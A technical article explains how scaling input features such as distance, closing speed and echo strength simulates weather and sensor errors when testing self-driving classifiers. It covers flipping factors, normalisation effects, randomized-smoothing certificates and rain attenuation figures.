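# Simulating weather and sensor noise in self-driving perception by scaling input features

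## What the vehicle measures and how its data shift

A self-driving vehicle has cameras, lidar and radar, and software that uses their measurements to steer, accelerate and brake. Parts of that software are classifiers, programs that take in numbers, called features, and return a category such as "pedestrian" or "brake". Features include the distance to an object, its closing speed (the rate at which that distance shrinks), the brightness of a pixel, and the number of lidar points that land on the object.

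A classifier learns from recorded examples. If these come mostly from dry, calm days, then rain, snow, ice, wind and pedestrians who move unpredictably will produce numbers unlike the ones it learned from. Li, Liu and colleagues note in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) that recordings of such conditions are hard to collect and expensive to label. An easier substitute is to multiply features recorded in good weather by chosen factors and see whether the classifier's output changes. For example, multiplying the distance by 1.1 imitates a sensor that reads 10% too far. Whether such a factor resembles real weather depends on how the sensors work and how the weather changes their readings.

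### From the sensor to the brake

The common modular design is a chain of five stages (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). Sensing delivers raw data, perception finds and labels objects in the data, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning picks a path and a speed, and control operates the steering, throttle and brakes.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. Radar detected her roughly six seconds before impact and lidar soon after, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. For the next five seconds, the software's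 label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The software used that label to predict her path. When the label was vehicle or bicycle, it assumed she was travelling in the same direction as the Uber, one lane over, which gave no reason to brake. The system recognised a bicycle moving into its path 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake safely, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

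In a modular system like this, errors pass from one stage to the next, which Kapse counts among the main weaknesses of the design. But Li and colleagues point out that a classifier's mistake may not change what the vehicle does, so they test the whole system as well as the perception stage.

Some vehicles use an end-to-end system, in which one neural network maps raw sensor data directly to driving commands without a separate classifier. ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989, took a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32 units and returned a steering direction. A tester can multiply the pixel or range values that enter such a network, but it has no explicit "distance to the pedestrian" value to multiply.

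### Camera, lidar and radar

A camera focuses light through a lens onto a grid of light-sensitive cells behind a mosaic of colour filters, and a processor then reconstructs a full colour for each pixel. The image is flat, so depth can only be estimated from geometry (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026). The reference camera in their paper, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, delivers 2448 by 2048 pixels ten times a second over a field of view 81° wide, which gives a focal length f of about 1,430 pixels. A person of height H at distance d appears f·H/d pixels tall, so someone 1.7 m tall at 30 m fills about 80 pixels. Camera features include pixel brightness, the contrast between the person and the background, and the position and height of the box that a detector draws around the person. Software can also estimate distance from the height of the box by assuming a body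 height and reversing the formula.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse takes about 200 nanoseconds to reach an object 30 m away and return, and each nanosecond of delay corresponds to 15 cm of distance. Thousands of pulses sent in different directions produce a cloud of points. The lidar that Possenti and colleagues use spaces its points as finely as 0.2° horizontally and 0.1° vertically. At that spacing, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide collects around 150 points at 30 m and around 40 at 60 m, since doubling the distance quarters the count. Lidar also gives the strength of each return and the height and width of each object's cluster of points. The Uber vehicle used its lidar data to classify objects as well as to locate them, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

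Radar sends out radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 GHz in cars, and analyses the echo. The transmitted frequency usually rises steadily, so it is higher by the time an echo returns, and the difference between the transmitted and echo frequencies is proportional to distance. Motion also shifts the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect), by about 5 kHz for a closing speed of 10 m/s at 77 GHz. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, gives the output as range, Doppler velocity and horizontal angle, to which newer "4D" radars add elevation. Radar measures closing speed directly, but a pedestrian crossing at right angles to the beam produces almost no Doppler shift. Echo strength is another feature, and it depends heavily on material. Metal returns a strong echo while wood is nearly transparent, as *AD²* (2026) notes. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse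 Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) links radar's coarse spatial resolution to weak detection of pedestrians.

### Distribution shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese sign.

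Covariate shift is a narrower kind of change, in which the distribution of the inputs, p(x), changes but p(y|x), the probability that y is the right answer for an input x, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then runs at night. Brightness and contrast drop, but the correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change. The terms are used loosely, and *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which traces covariate shift in driving to lighting and weather, treats "distributional shift" as another name for it.

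Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 m ahead and the vehicle is closing at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The vehicle can wait a moment before braking on dry asphalt, but on ice it must brake at once because it needs far more road to stop. Both features have the same values in either case. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes a similar case in traffic signal control, where the same number of cars in each lane can precede quite different traffic over the following minutes. The type of shift depends on the classifier's inputs. If engineers add a measurement of road friction, the icy road becomes a change in x, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift.

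*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates covariate shift by transforming x and keeping y, and concept shift by keeping x and reassigning y. Multiplying a feature by a factor while keeping the labels is therefore a way to simulate covariate shift. The paper describes p(y|x) as only approximately stable under such transformations, and for a feature like distance the approximation can be poor. A blurred picture of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, but a scaled distance can equal one that had a different label in the training data. Suppose the car should brake for anyone nearer than 25 m, and a faulty sensor reads 25% too far. A pedestrian at 24 m then gives a reading of 30 m. The correct label for that reading was "do not brake" in the training data but is now "brake", which is strictly a concept shift.

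The correct answer for a scaled input is the label of the original scene, since the pedestrian has not moved. Testers need this label even more when scaling pushes a feature beyond the range of the training data, for instance from 100 m to 125 m when the recordings stop at 100 m. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in such regions, where the training data contain no answer to compare with.

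### Additive and multiplicative error

An additive error is the same size whatever the true value, while a multiplicative error, or multiplicative bias, is proportional to the true value. For example, an error of 2 m at every distance is additive. An error of 10% is multiplicative, so it is 1 m at a distance of 10 m and 10 m at 100 m.

| True distance | Reading with a 2 m error | Factor needed to imitate that reading | Reading with a 10% error |
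|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12 m | 1.20 | 11 m |
| 20 m | 22 m | 1.10 | 22 m |
| 100 m | 102 m | 1.02 | 110 m |

The two errors are equal only at 20 m. No single factor reproduces the 2 m error at every distance. A factor of 1.20 matches it at 10 m but produces a 20 m error at 100 m.

Real sensors produce both additive and multiplicative errors. Zhang and colleagues report that a swing from −20 °C to +60 °C lengthens a lidar's time delay by about 6.8 nanoseconds. At 15 cm per nanosecond, that adds roughly 1 m to every distance, near or far. Possenti and colleagues model the ageing of a radar amplifier as a uniform loss of gain across all echoes, which a scale factor below 1 on echo strength describes well. Distance estimated from a camera image can also carry a multiplicative error. If the software assumes a body height of 1.7 m and the pedestrian is a child of 1.36 m, the estimate is 25%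 too long whether the child is 10 m or 100 m away.

Some faults combine a factor and an offset. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit; the conversion has a factor of 1.8 and an offset of 32. Rain weakens the signal more over a longer path, so the right factor for echo strength changes with distance. Rain and snow can also cause false returns, which are detections that come from a raindrop or snowflake where there is no object. Scaling cannot create these, because zero lidar points times any number is still zero.

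### Where the five conditions fit

Li and colleagues sort natural distribution shift (shift that no attacker caused) into three classes by origin:

- **Environment noise** disturbs the signal during capture. Their list has snow, rain, fog and sunlight.
- **Sensor noise** comes from imperfections in the sensor. They model it as uniform noise, where every error within a band is equally likely, Gaussian noise, where errors follow a bell curve, and impulse noise, where a few readings jump to extreme values.
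- **Object noise** is variation in the object's shape, state or viewing angle. The list has scale, shear, rotation and motion blur. "Scale" here means the size of the object and has nothing to do with a scale factor on a feature.

The borders are soft even within the paper, which lists motion blur under object noise but illustrates sensor noise with a motion-blurred photograph.

Rain and falling snow fit easily as environment noise. Snow on the ground is harder to classify because it covers lane markings, but a camera that records a white road has recorded it accurately. Ice does not appear in the list. Ice on a sensor can count as environment noise, since slush that freezes on a lens blocks the view, and Possenti and colleagues class ice on a lidar window as environmental. Ice on the road does not fit the scheme, because every sensor can give the right distance and closing speed while the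 vehicle is unable to stop. Wind is also hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues name wind and road-surface changes as effects that act directly on the vehicle but that perception sensors usually do not detect. Wind becomes environment noise only when it blows leaves or dirt onto a sensor.

The same distinction applies to pedestrians. One who crouches or carries a large umbrella changes shape, which is object noise, but one who steps off the kerb without warning may look ordinary to every sensor. Li and colleagues put the behaviour of other road users in a separate class of "dynamic" scenarios, which affect planning and control. In Tempe the road was dry and lit by street lights, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, and two sensors had detected Herzberg in time. The failure was in the system's design, which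 "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB report quoted by WUNC. Multiplying her measured distance by a factor would probably not have exposed that flaw.

Safety engineers also distinguish between a sensor that is broken and one that works but has reached its limits. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety, covers hazards from electrical and electronic parts that malfunction, such as a lidar whose laser has lost power. ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards from parts that work as designed but perform too poorly for the situation, such as an undamaged lidar in dense fog.

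The same scale factor can represent either case. Halving the echo strength can simulate a failing amplifier or a dirty radome (the plastic cover in front of a radar antenna). The tester has to record which one it represents, because a failing amplifier calls for a repair, while a dirty radome calls for cleaning or a limit on where the vehicle may drive.

### The test in one formula

For each feature x, the tester chooses a scale factor s and gives the classifier the product in place of the recorded value:

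x' = s·x

Each feature has its own factor, and a factor of 1 leaves the feature unchanged. For example, a pedestrian might be recorded at 30 m, with a closing speed of 10 m/s and 150 lidar points. Factors of 1.1, 1 and 0.5 change these values to 33 m, 10 m/s and 75 points.

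## How scaling a feature changes a classifier's output

Scaling a feature does not always change the classifier's decision. The size of the factor needed to change it depends on the classifier's formula, the values of the other features, and any step that rescales the input beforehand. A two-feature classifier is enough to show most of these effects by hand.

### A braking classifier

The classifier takes the closing speed v, in m/s, and the distance d to a pedestrian, in metres, and computes a score:

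z = 0.6v − 0.2d + 1

The classifier returns "brake" if the score z is above 0 and "do not brake" otherwise. The weights are 0.6 and −0.2, and the intercept is 1. All three values are made up for illustration. The classifier is logistic, so it converts the score into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

The same rule is equivalent to braking if d is less than 3v + 5, so the vehicle brakes for anyone nearer than the distance it travels in three seconds plus a margin of 5 m.

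Suppose the closing speed is 10 m/s and the pedestrian is 30 m away. The score is 6 − 6 + 1 = 1, the probability of "brake" is 0.73, and the vehicle brakes. If a faulty sensor reads the distance 20% too long, d becomes 36 m. The score drops to 6 − 7.2 + 1 = −0.2 and the probability to 0.45. The vehicle then does not brake, although the pedestrian is 30 m away.

### The flipping factor

A tester can calculate the exact factor at which the decision changes. Take one feature with value x and weight w. Multiplying x by s adds (s − 1)wx to the score, and the new score is zero when

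s* = 1 − z/(wx)

For the distance, wx is −6, so s* = 1 + 1/6 ≈ 1.17. That factor turns 30 m into 35 m, which equals 3v + 5. For the closing speed, wx is +6 and s* is 0.83. The decision therefore stays the same if the distance is up to 17% too long or the closing speed is up to 17% too low.

The tolerance varies from scene to scene. With the pedestrian at 20 m and the same closing speed, the score is 3 and the flipping factor for distance rises to 1.75. At 50 m the score is −3, so the vehicle does not brake. The flipping factor is 0.7, so a distance reading 30% too short would cause needless braking.

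The formula can give a negative number. For a pedestrian 4 m away and a closing speed of 2 m/s, the flipping factor for speed is −0.17. Scale factors are positive, so no scaling error in the speed can flip the decision. The pedestrian is inside the 5 m margin, where the classifier returns "brake" at any closing speed.

### One factor for all features

If a tester multiplies both features by 1.2 in the original scene, the classifier's output doesn't change. The speed contributes 7.2 instead of 6 and the distance contributes −7.2 instead of −6, so the two changes cancel.

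For the general case, write w·x for the sum of every feature multiplied by its weight, and c for the intercept. A common factor s gives the score

z(s) = s(w·x) + c

As the common factor s grows from zero, the score s(w·x) + c changes linearly from c. It reaches zero at s = −c/(w·x), so a positive factor can flip the decision only if w·x and the intercept c have opposite signs. If the classifier has no intercept, a common positive factor never flips the decision.

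The braking classifier has c = 1, so scaling both features by a common factor can flip its decision only when w·x is negative, which happens when d is greater than 3v. At 10 m/s and 32 m, w·x is −0.4 and the decision flips at a factor of 2.5. At 10 m/s and 50 m, w·x is −4 and the decision flips at a factor of 0.25. Both factors are extreme because d/v, the time to collision at a constant closing speed, stays the same when both features grow together, and apart from the 5 m margin, the classifier uses only this ratio.

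Whether to scale features by a common factor or separate ones depends on where the features come from. Some software calculates closing speed from successive lidar or camera distances. If every distance is 20% too long, the calculated speed is also 20% too high, so the tester should scale both by a common factor. If the speed comes from radar, an error in the camera distance doesn't affect it, so the tester should scale only the distance. Choosing the wrong method produces changes in the classifier's output that would not happen on the road, or hides changes that would.

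### Random factors

The tester uses a fixed factor to imitate a steady error, and draws a new factor for each reading to imitate an error that varies.

Suppose the speed and the distance are each multiplied by an independent random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. In the original scene, one feature adds 6 points to the score and the other subtracts 6, so each factor alone would give the score a standard deviation of 0.6. The variances of independent errors add, so together they give the score a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85 around its mean of 1. If the factors follow a normal distribution, the score falls below zero about 12% of the time.

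This figure depends strongly on the correlation between the factors. At a correlation of 0.5, the errors partly cancel and the flip probability drops to about 5%, while at −0.5 it rises to about 17%. Adding a steady error to the random one has a larger effect. If the distance factor has a mean of 1.1 and the two factors are independent, the flip probability is about 32%.

The classifier's reported probability is a poor indicator of these risks. The following three scenes each have a score of 1 and a reported probability of 0.73, but their flip probabilities under independent 10% errors differ greatly.

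| Closing speed | Distance | Standard deviation of the score | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 15 m | 0.42 | 1% |
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 0.85 | 12% |
| 20 m/s | 60 m | 1.70 | 28% |

Additive errors of a fixed size would give the same flip probability in all three rows, but multiplicative errors grow with the features while the score stays at 1.

Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, define the robustness of a single prediction as the probability that naturally occurring errors leave it unchanged. They calculate this probability exactly for linear classifiers with normally distributed errors. For other classifiers, they run the classifier on randomly distorted copies of the input and count how often the prediction changes. They used 10,000 copies per input on their two simple datasets, enough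 to estimate a 12% probability of change to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

They also applied the method to a neural network that predicts fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables. The weather dataset included ten alternative versions of each hour, so they could estimate the errors separately for each prediction. Most predictions had almost no chance of changing, and none had more than a 50% chance.

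The precision of an estimated share depends on the number of samples, not the number of features. Scher and Trügler's warning that sampling fails for inputs with very many features, such as images, therefore seems too pessimistic for scale tests. The harder problem with images is specifying a realistic distribution of errors across millions of pixels.

Multiplicative noise is often considered gentler than additive noise. Kausik (2022), in *Psychophysical Machine Learning*, argues that it distorts weak and strong parts of a signal in proportion, while additive noise can swamp weak but important parts. For an individual feature, such as a pixel of brightness 10, an additive error of 20 could wipe out the value, while a 10% error changes it by only 1.

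The argument does not apply to the score. At 20 m/s and 60 m, the two features contribute 12 and −12, so a 10% error in either one changes the score by 1.2, more than the 1 that remains after they cancel. Kausik goes further and assumes that the noise weakens the meaningful part of the signal by a fraction equal to the noise's strength. The paper does not prove this assumption but uses it to design a training method. Its experiments on handwritten characters measure accuracy on clean test images, so they provide no evidence about sensor errors.

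### Zeros and logarithms

Scaling cannot change a closing speed of zero or create lidar points where there are none. If the car and a pedestrian 8 m away are both standing still, the score is −0.6, and speed has no flipping factor because the formula would divide by zero. Yet a false speed reading of 1.5 m/s would raise the score to 0.3 and trigger braking. Testers therefore have to add errors to features at or near zero as well as scale them. A positive factor also cannot change a feature's sign, so it cannot make an approaching pedestrian appear to recede.

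Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(s·x) = log s + log x

Multiplying any distance by 1.2 adds 0.18 to its natural logarithm. If a classifier used the logarithm of distance with a weight of −6, this scaling would lower its score by 1.1 at every distance. In the braking classifier, the same scaling lowers the score by 0.4 at 10 m and by 2.4 at 60 m.

A tester who wants equal steps up and down on a logarithmic scale should pair a factor of 1.2 with 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83, not 0.8. Radar software often gives echo strength in decibels, which are already logarithmic. To halve an echo's power, the tester subtracts 3 dB, for example from 20 dB to 17 dB. Multiplying the 20 dB value by 0.5 would give 10 dB, a tenfold loss of power.

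Zero is a problem here too, because it has no logarithm. A common workaround for counts such as lidar points is to take the logarithm of the count plus one, but then multiplying the count by a factor no longer shifts the result by a constant amount.

### Standardised inputs

Many classifiers work with standardised features. The software subtracts the feature's mean in the training data, m, and divides the result by its standard deviation there, sd, so that x̃ = (x − m)/sd. If a sensor error multiplies the raw value by s, the standardised value becomes

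s·x̃ + (s − 1)·m/sd

The error that was a pure factor on the raw value is now a factor plus a shift.

Suppose the training distances have a mean of 40 m and a standard deviation of 20 m. A distance of 30 m then has a standardised value of −0.5. If the sensor reads 20% too long, it reports 36 m, which has a standardised value of −0.2. A tester who instead multiplies −0.5 by 1.2 gets −0.6, which corresponds to 28 m. This moves the simulated pedestrian closer instead of farther away, so the braking score rises to 1.4 when it should have dropped to −0.2. A pedestrian at 40 m would not move, because their standardised value is 0.

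The tester can avoid this by scaling the raw reading and letting the software standardise the result. If only standardised values are available, the formula above gives the correct distortion.

### Decision trees

A decision tree compares features with thresholds one at a time. A small tree might return "brake" if the distance is below 35 m and the closing speed is above 5 m/s. At 30 m and 10 m/s, multiplying the distance by 1.16 doesn't change the decision, but multiplying it by 1.17 does. In a logistic classifier, the probability of "brake" would fall gradually as the factor increased, which gives the tester some warning.

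The tree compares each feature's value x with a threshold t, so its output can flip when the scaling factor passes t/x, which is 35/30 for the distance and 5/10 for the speed. Errors in different features do not cancel, because the tree never adds the features together. Scaling both features by 1.2 raises the distance to 36 m and flips the tree's output, but leaves the logistic classifier's score at 1. With independent 10% random errors, the tree's output has about a 5% chance of flipping in this scene, almost entirely because of errors in the distance.

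Random forests combine many trees with different thresholds, so their output changes in many small steps. A tester needs closely spaced scaling factors to find the step at which the majority vote changes.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers. Each layer calculates weighted sums, usually adds an intercept to each, and applies a simple function to the results. A popular choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

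If a ReLU network has no intercepts, multiplying its input by a positive factor s multiplies its final scores by s. Each weighted sum is multiplied by s, and ReLU keeps the factor because max(0, s·a) = s·max(0, a). Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) show in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (the "bias" in the title means the intercepts) that the same holds for the convolution and pooling layers of image classifiers. The class with the highest score therefore stays the same.

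Scaling the input can change the classifier's confidence without changing the ranking of the classes. An image classifier usually converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. For three classes with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 67%. Halving the input halves the scores and lowers this to 51%. If the vehicle acts only on detections above 60%, it will ignore this object.

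Geng and colleagues trained networks with and without intercepts and multiplied every pixel of the test images by factors from 1 down to 0.0001. The table gives some of the accuracies for two standard image datasets, ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

| Network | s = 1 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with intercepts | 75.4% | 66.7% | 47.3% | 0.2% |
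| ImageNet, without intercepts | 73.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-100, with intercepts | 67.6% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, without intercepts | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% | 67.3% |

At the smallest factors, the networks with intercepts do no better than guessing, probably because every image is then almost black and the intercepts alone determine the answer. Similarly, the braking classifier's score approaches its intercept of 1 when both features shrink towards zero. Adding darkened images to the training data brought these networks roughly level with the others for factors from 0.25 to 0.01, but not for 0.001 and below. The invariance holds only when one factor applies to the entire image, so it does not cover a shadow or a smear that darkens one part.

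*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes how a ReLU network with intercepts divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Inside each region, z(s) = s(w·x) + c still holds, with weights and an intercept specific to that region. As s grows, the input crosses from one region to another and the slope of z(s) changes.

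As the scaling factor grows, a classifier's decision can flip and then flip back. For example, a small network with one feature, x, might classify by the sign of the score 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 4·ReLU(x − 2). At x = 1 the score is 1. Scaling x by 2 lowers the score to −1, but scaling it by 3 brings it back to 1. A tester who tries only a factor of 3 would miss the changed decision at factors between 1.5 and 2.5.

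As the scaling factor grows, the input eventually reaches a last region and stays there. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost any input, the network's confidence in one class then approaches 100%. That class may be wrong, so high confidence after scaling is not evidence that the decision is right. The theorem requires that no two classes share the same weights in the last region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel brightness has a maximum, but it is relevant to features such as distance or point counts if the software does not cap them.

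Later papers offer remedies. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) accounts for uncertainty about the network's weights, whereas standard training produces a single set of weights. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class and proves that, for almost any input, the network predicts this class once the scaling factor is large enough. The vehicle could treat that prediction as a warning that the input is unlike the training data.

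### Normalisation inside the network

Many networks also standardise values between their layers. In batch normalisation, the network subtracts a mean from each neuron's weighted sum and divides by a standard deviation. It calculates both from the current batch of examples during training, but normally uses stored averages from training afterwards. Multiplying a weighted sum by a factor then both scales and shifts its standardised value, as with standardised inputs, so removing the intercepts alone does not make a network with batch normalisation immune to a common factor.

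Batch normalisation cancels a scaling factor applied to the whole dataset, provided the network recalculates its statistics from the scaled data, but not a factor applied to a single example (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, *Layer Normalization*, 2016). *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) notes the same property for the examples in one batch.

A test can miss the effect of scaling if the tester leaves a network with batch normalisation in training mode. Suppose the tester halves the brightness of every image. The network recalculates its statistics from the darkened batch, so the factor cancels at the first normalisation step and the flip rate is close to zero. In the vehicle, the stored statistics would not adapt, and the darkening could well flip decisions. The tester therefore has to run the network in the mode that the vehicle uses.

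Layer normalisation, which Ba and his co-authors introduced, calculates the mean and standard deviation across all the neurons in a layer for one example at a time. Instance normalisation does so across the pixels of each channel of a single image. Both calculate these statistics from the distorted input, so a common factor cancels in the vehicle as well as in the test. In layer normalisation, it cancels only if the layer adds no intercepts before normalising. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) describes a simpler version that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it cancels a common factor but not a common shift. None of these methods cancels factors that differ between features.

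*Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) describes a wrapper for existing networks that makes scaling or shifting the input image scale or shift the output in the same way, without changing the network's internal layers.

Invariance to a common scale factor is usually desirable for image brightness, but not for distance and speed, whose absolute size matters. Suppose a person stands 4 m from a stationary car. The braking classifier's score is 0.2, so it keeps the brakes on. Without the intercept, multiplying all the features by the same positive factor would not change the classifier's decision, but the score would be −0.8 and the car would release the brakes.

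### Certificates for multiplicative change

A scale test covers only the factors the tester tries. A certificate is a proof that the classifier's output stays the same for every factor in a range. For the braking classifier, the factor at which the output flips already provides this proof. Exact solutions are rarely practical for large neural networks, and randomized smoothing is a popular alternative.

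Smoothing builds a new classifier that runs the original on many randomly distorted copies of the input and returns the most frequent answer. If one answer wins by a wide margin, a small further distortion cannot change the result. The standard method adds normally distributed noise, and *Position* (2025) points out that the resulting guarantees cover additive perturbations. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the method to transformations whose parameters add up, such as rotations, where 20° followed by 30° makes 50°. The extended method can also handle scaling, because multiplying scale factors adds their logarithms.

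Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, work with the factors directly. They draw them from a Rayleigh distribution, a lopsided distribution over positive numbers, and set it so that half the factors fall below 1. Let p be the share of distorted copies that give the winning answer, and suppose p is above one half. They prove that the smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every factor between

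√(ln p / ln ½) and √(ln(1 − p) / ln ½)

At a share of 60%, the certified factors range from 0.86 to 1.15. The range widens to 0.39–1.82 at a share of 90% and to 0.12–2.58 at 99%. A second theorem covers several independent factors at once.

The braking classifier shows how tight these limits are. At 10 m/s and 30 m, it returns "brake" for any distance factor below 1.17, and 61% of the random factors fall below that value. The formula then gives a range from 0.84 to 1.17. The upper limit is exactly the factor at which the output flips. The lower limit is too cautious, because a shorter distance never stops this classifier from braking, but the theorem has to hold for every classifier with the same p, including one that fails for small factors.

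The proof has several conditions:

- Two factors in a row must have the same effect as their product. Rounding and clipping break this rule. For instance, a pixel of brightness 200 multiplied by 1.5 stops at the maximum of 255, and dividing by 1.5 afterwards gives 170.
- The share p comes from a sample, so the tester has to use a cautious lower estimate. Muravev and Petiushko accept a 0.1% chance of error, and their classifier declines to answer when no class has a clear majority.
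- The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier. It proves nothing about the original one.

Muravev and Petiushko tested the method on gamma correction, which raises each pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) to a power. Applying two gamma corrections in a row multiplies their exponents, so the theorem applies, but the experiment does not directly test scaled brightness. Their smoothed classifier withstood actual distortions about as well as an ordinary one trained on distorted images, which suggests that smoothing adds little robustness, though it does provide a proof. They could certify a much smaller share of images when they accounted for the fact that standard images store only 256 brightness levels per colour.

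*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certified correct answers for 68% of a sample of 500 ImageNet images under contrast factors from 0.6 to 1.4, the same share as Muravev and Petiushko's method. For gamma values from 0.5 to 1, it certified 66%, compared with 61% for their method. For contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2 combined with shifts of up to 25 pixels, it certified only 9%. Certification took roughly three seconds per image with either method, which is practical in a laboratory but too slow for a moving car.

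Korzh and colleagues' method still requires that two changes in a row be equivalent to one change of the same type. *GSmooth* (2022) relaxes this condition and can certify robustness to effects such as pixelation and several types of blur, although it certifies fewer images for these than for simpler changes.

Some errors grow with the signal. For example, a standard deviation of 10% in distance is 3 m at 30 m and 3.5 m at 35 m. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) explains that the standard additive method can fail when the noise varies this way, because its proof requires the same noise for the original and distorted inputs. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that the noise level may vary from input to input if it stays constant within each certified region. Smoothing over the scaling factor, or over the logarithm of the distance, avoids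 the problem because a 10% error then has the same spread at every distance.

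## Setting scale factors for rain

Rain removes a fixed fraction of a signal's power for every metre of wet air it crosses, so multiplying the power by a factor that changes with distance imitates this loss well. But raindrops also cause false returns, and water collects on lenses, lidar windows and radomes, so a tester needs more than one method.

### From decibels per kilometre to a factor

Engineers state attenuation in decibels per kilometre (dB/km), where each 3 dB lost roughly halves the power. Zhang and colleagues give about 10 dB/km for a 77 GHz radar in rain of 25 mm per hour (mm/h), and about 35 dB/km for a 905 nm lidar at what they treat as the same visibility.

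These are one-way figures, but an echo crosses the rain twice. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, therefore write the rain loss of a radar echo as exp(−2γr), where γ is the attenuation per unit of distance and r is the distance to the object. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, use the same expression for lidar. With γ in dB/km and the distance d in metres, the factor for echo power becomes

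s = 10^(−γd/5,000)

A signal reflected from an object 100 m away travels through 200 m of rain. The radar echo loses 2 dB and keeps 63% of its power, while the lidar echo loses 7 dB and keeps 20%. The last column of the table uses 11.4 dB/km, a better value for lidar in rain.

| Distance to object | Radar, 10 dB/km | Lidar, 35 dB/km | Lidar, 11.4 dB/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
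| 100 m | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 200 m | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Doubling the distance squares the scale factor. If a tester applied the 100 m radar factor of 0.63 at every range, echoes from 200 m would be almost 60% too strong and echoes from 50 m would be about 20% too weak.

The factor accounts only for the loss caused by rain, because the good-weather recording already includes the weakening of echoes with distance in clear air. If the software stores echo strength in decibels, the tester subtracts 2γd/1,000 instead of multiplying by the factor.

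The exponential form, exp(−2γr), takes γ in natural units, which the tester gets by dividing the dB/km value by 4.34. For an object at 0.1 km, using 11.4 dB/km without converting it gives a factor of 0.10 instead of 0.59.

### The lidar figure describes fog

Zhang and colleagues take their radar figure from a rain model published by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio standards. For the lidar figure, they cite a laboratory study of fog and smoke and a work on light rain, drizzle and heavy fog. They describe the lidar condition as visibility below 0.5 km and give no rain rate.

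*Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues, 2024) gives a fog formula that supports the suspicion that 35 dB/km is a fog value. The formula sets lidar attenuation in dB/km at roughly 17 divided by the visibility in kilometres, or about 33 dB/km when visibility is 0.5 km.

For rain, Kilic and colleagues use a power law in the rain rate R, in mm/h:

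γ = 1.45·R^0.64 dB/km

At 25 mm/h this gives 11.4 dB/km, about a third of the survey's 35 dB/km. Rain would have to fall at about 145 mm/h to reach the survey's figure. Weihmayr and colleagues use slightly different constants for lidar, which give 9.3 dB/km at 25 mm/h. Their radar constants give 11.4 dB/km, close to the survey's 10 dB/km.

So at equal rain rates, the air weakens radar and lidar echoes by similar amounts. Srivastav and Mandal (2023), in *Radars for Autonomous Driving*, reach the same conclusion with separate models, finding that both sensors perform well even in heavy rain, while fog severely weakens lidar and leaves radar unaffected. Using the 20% figure for a rainy day would therefore simulate the effect of fog on lidar.

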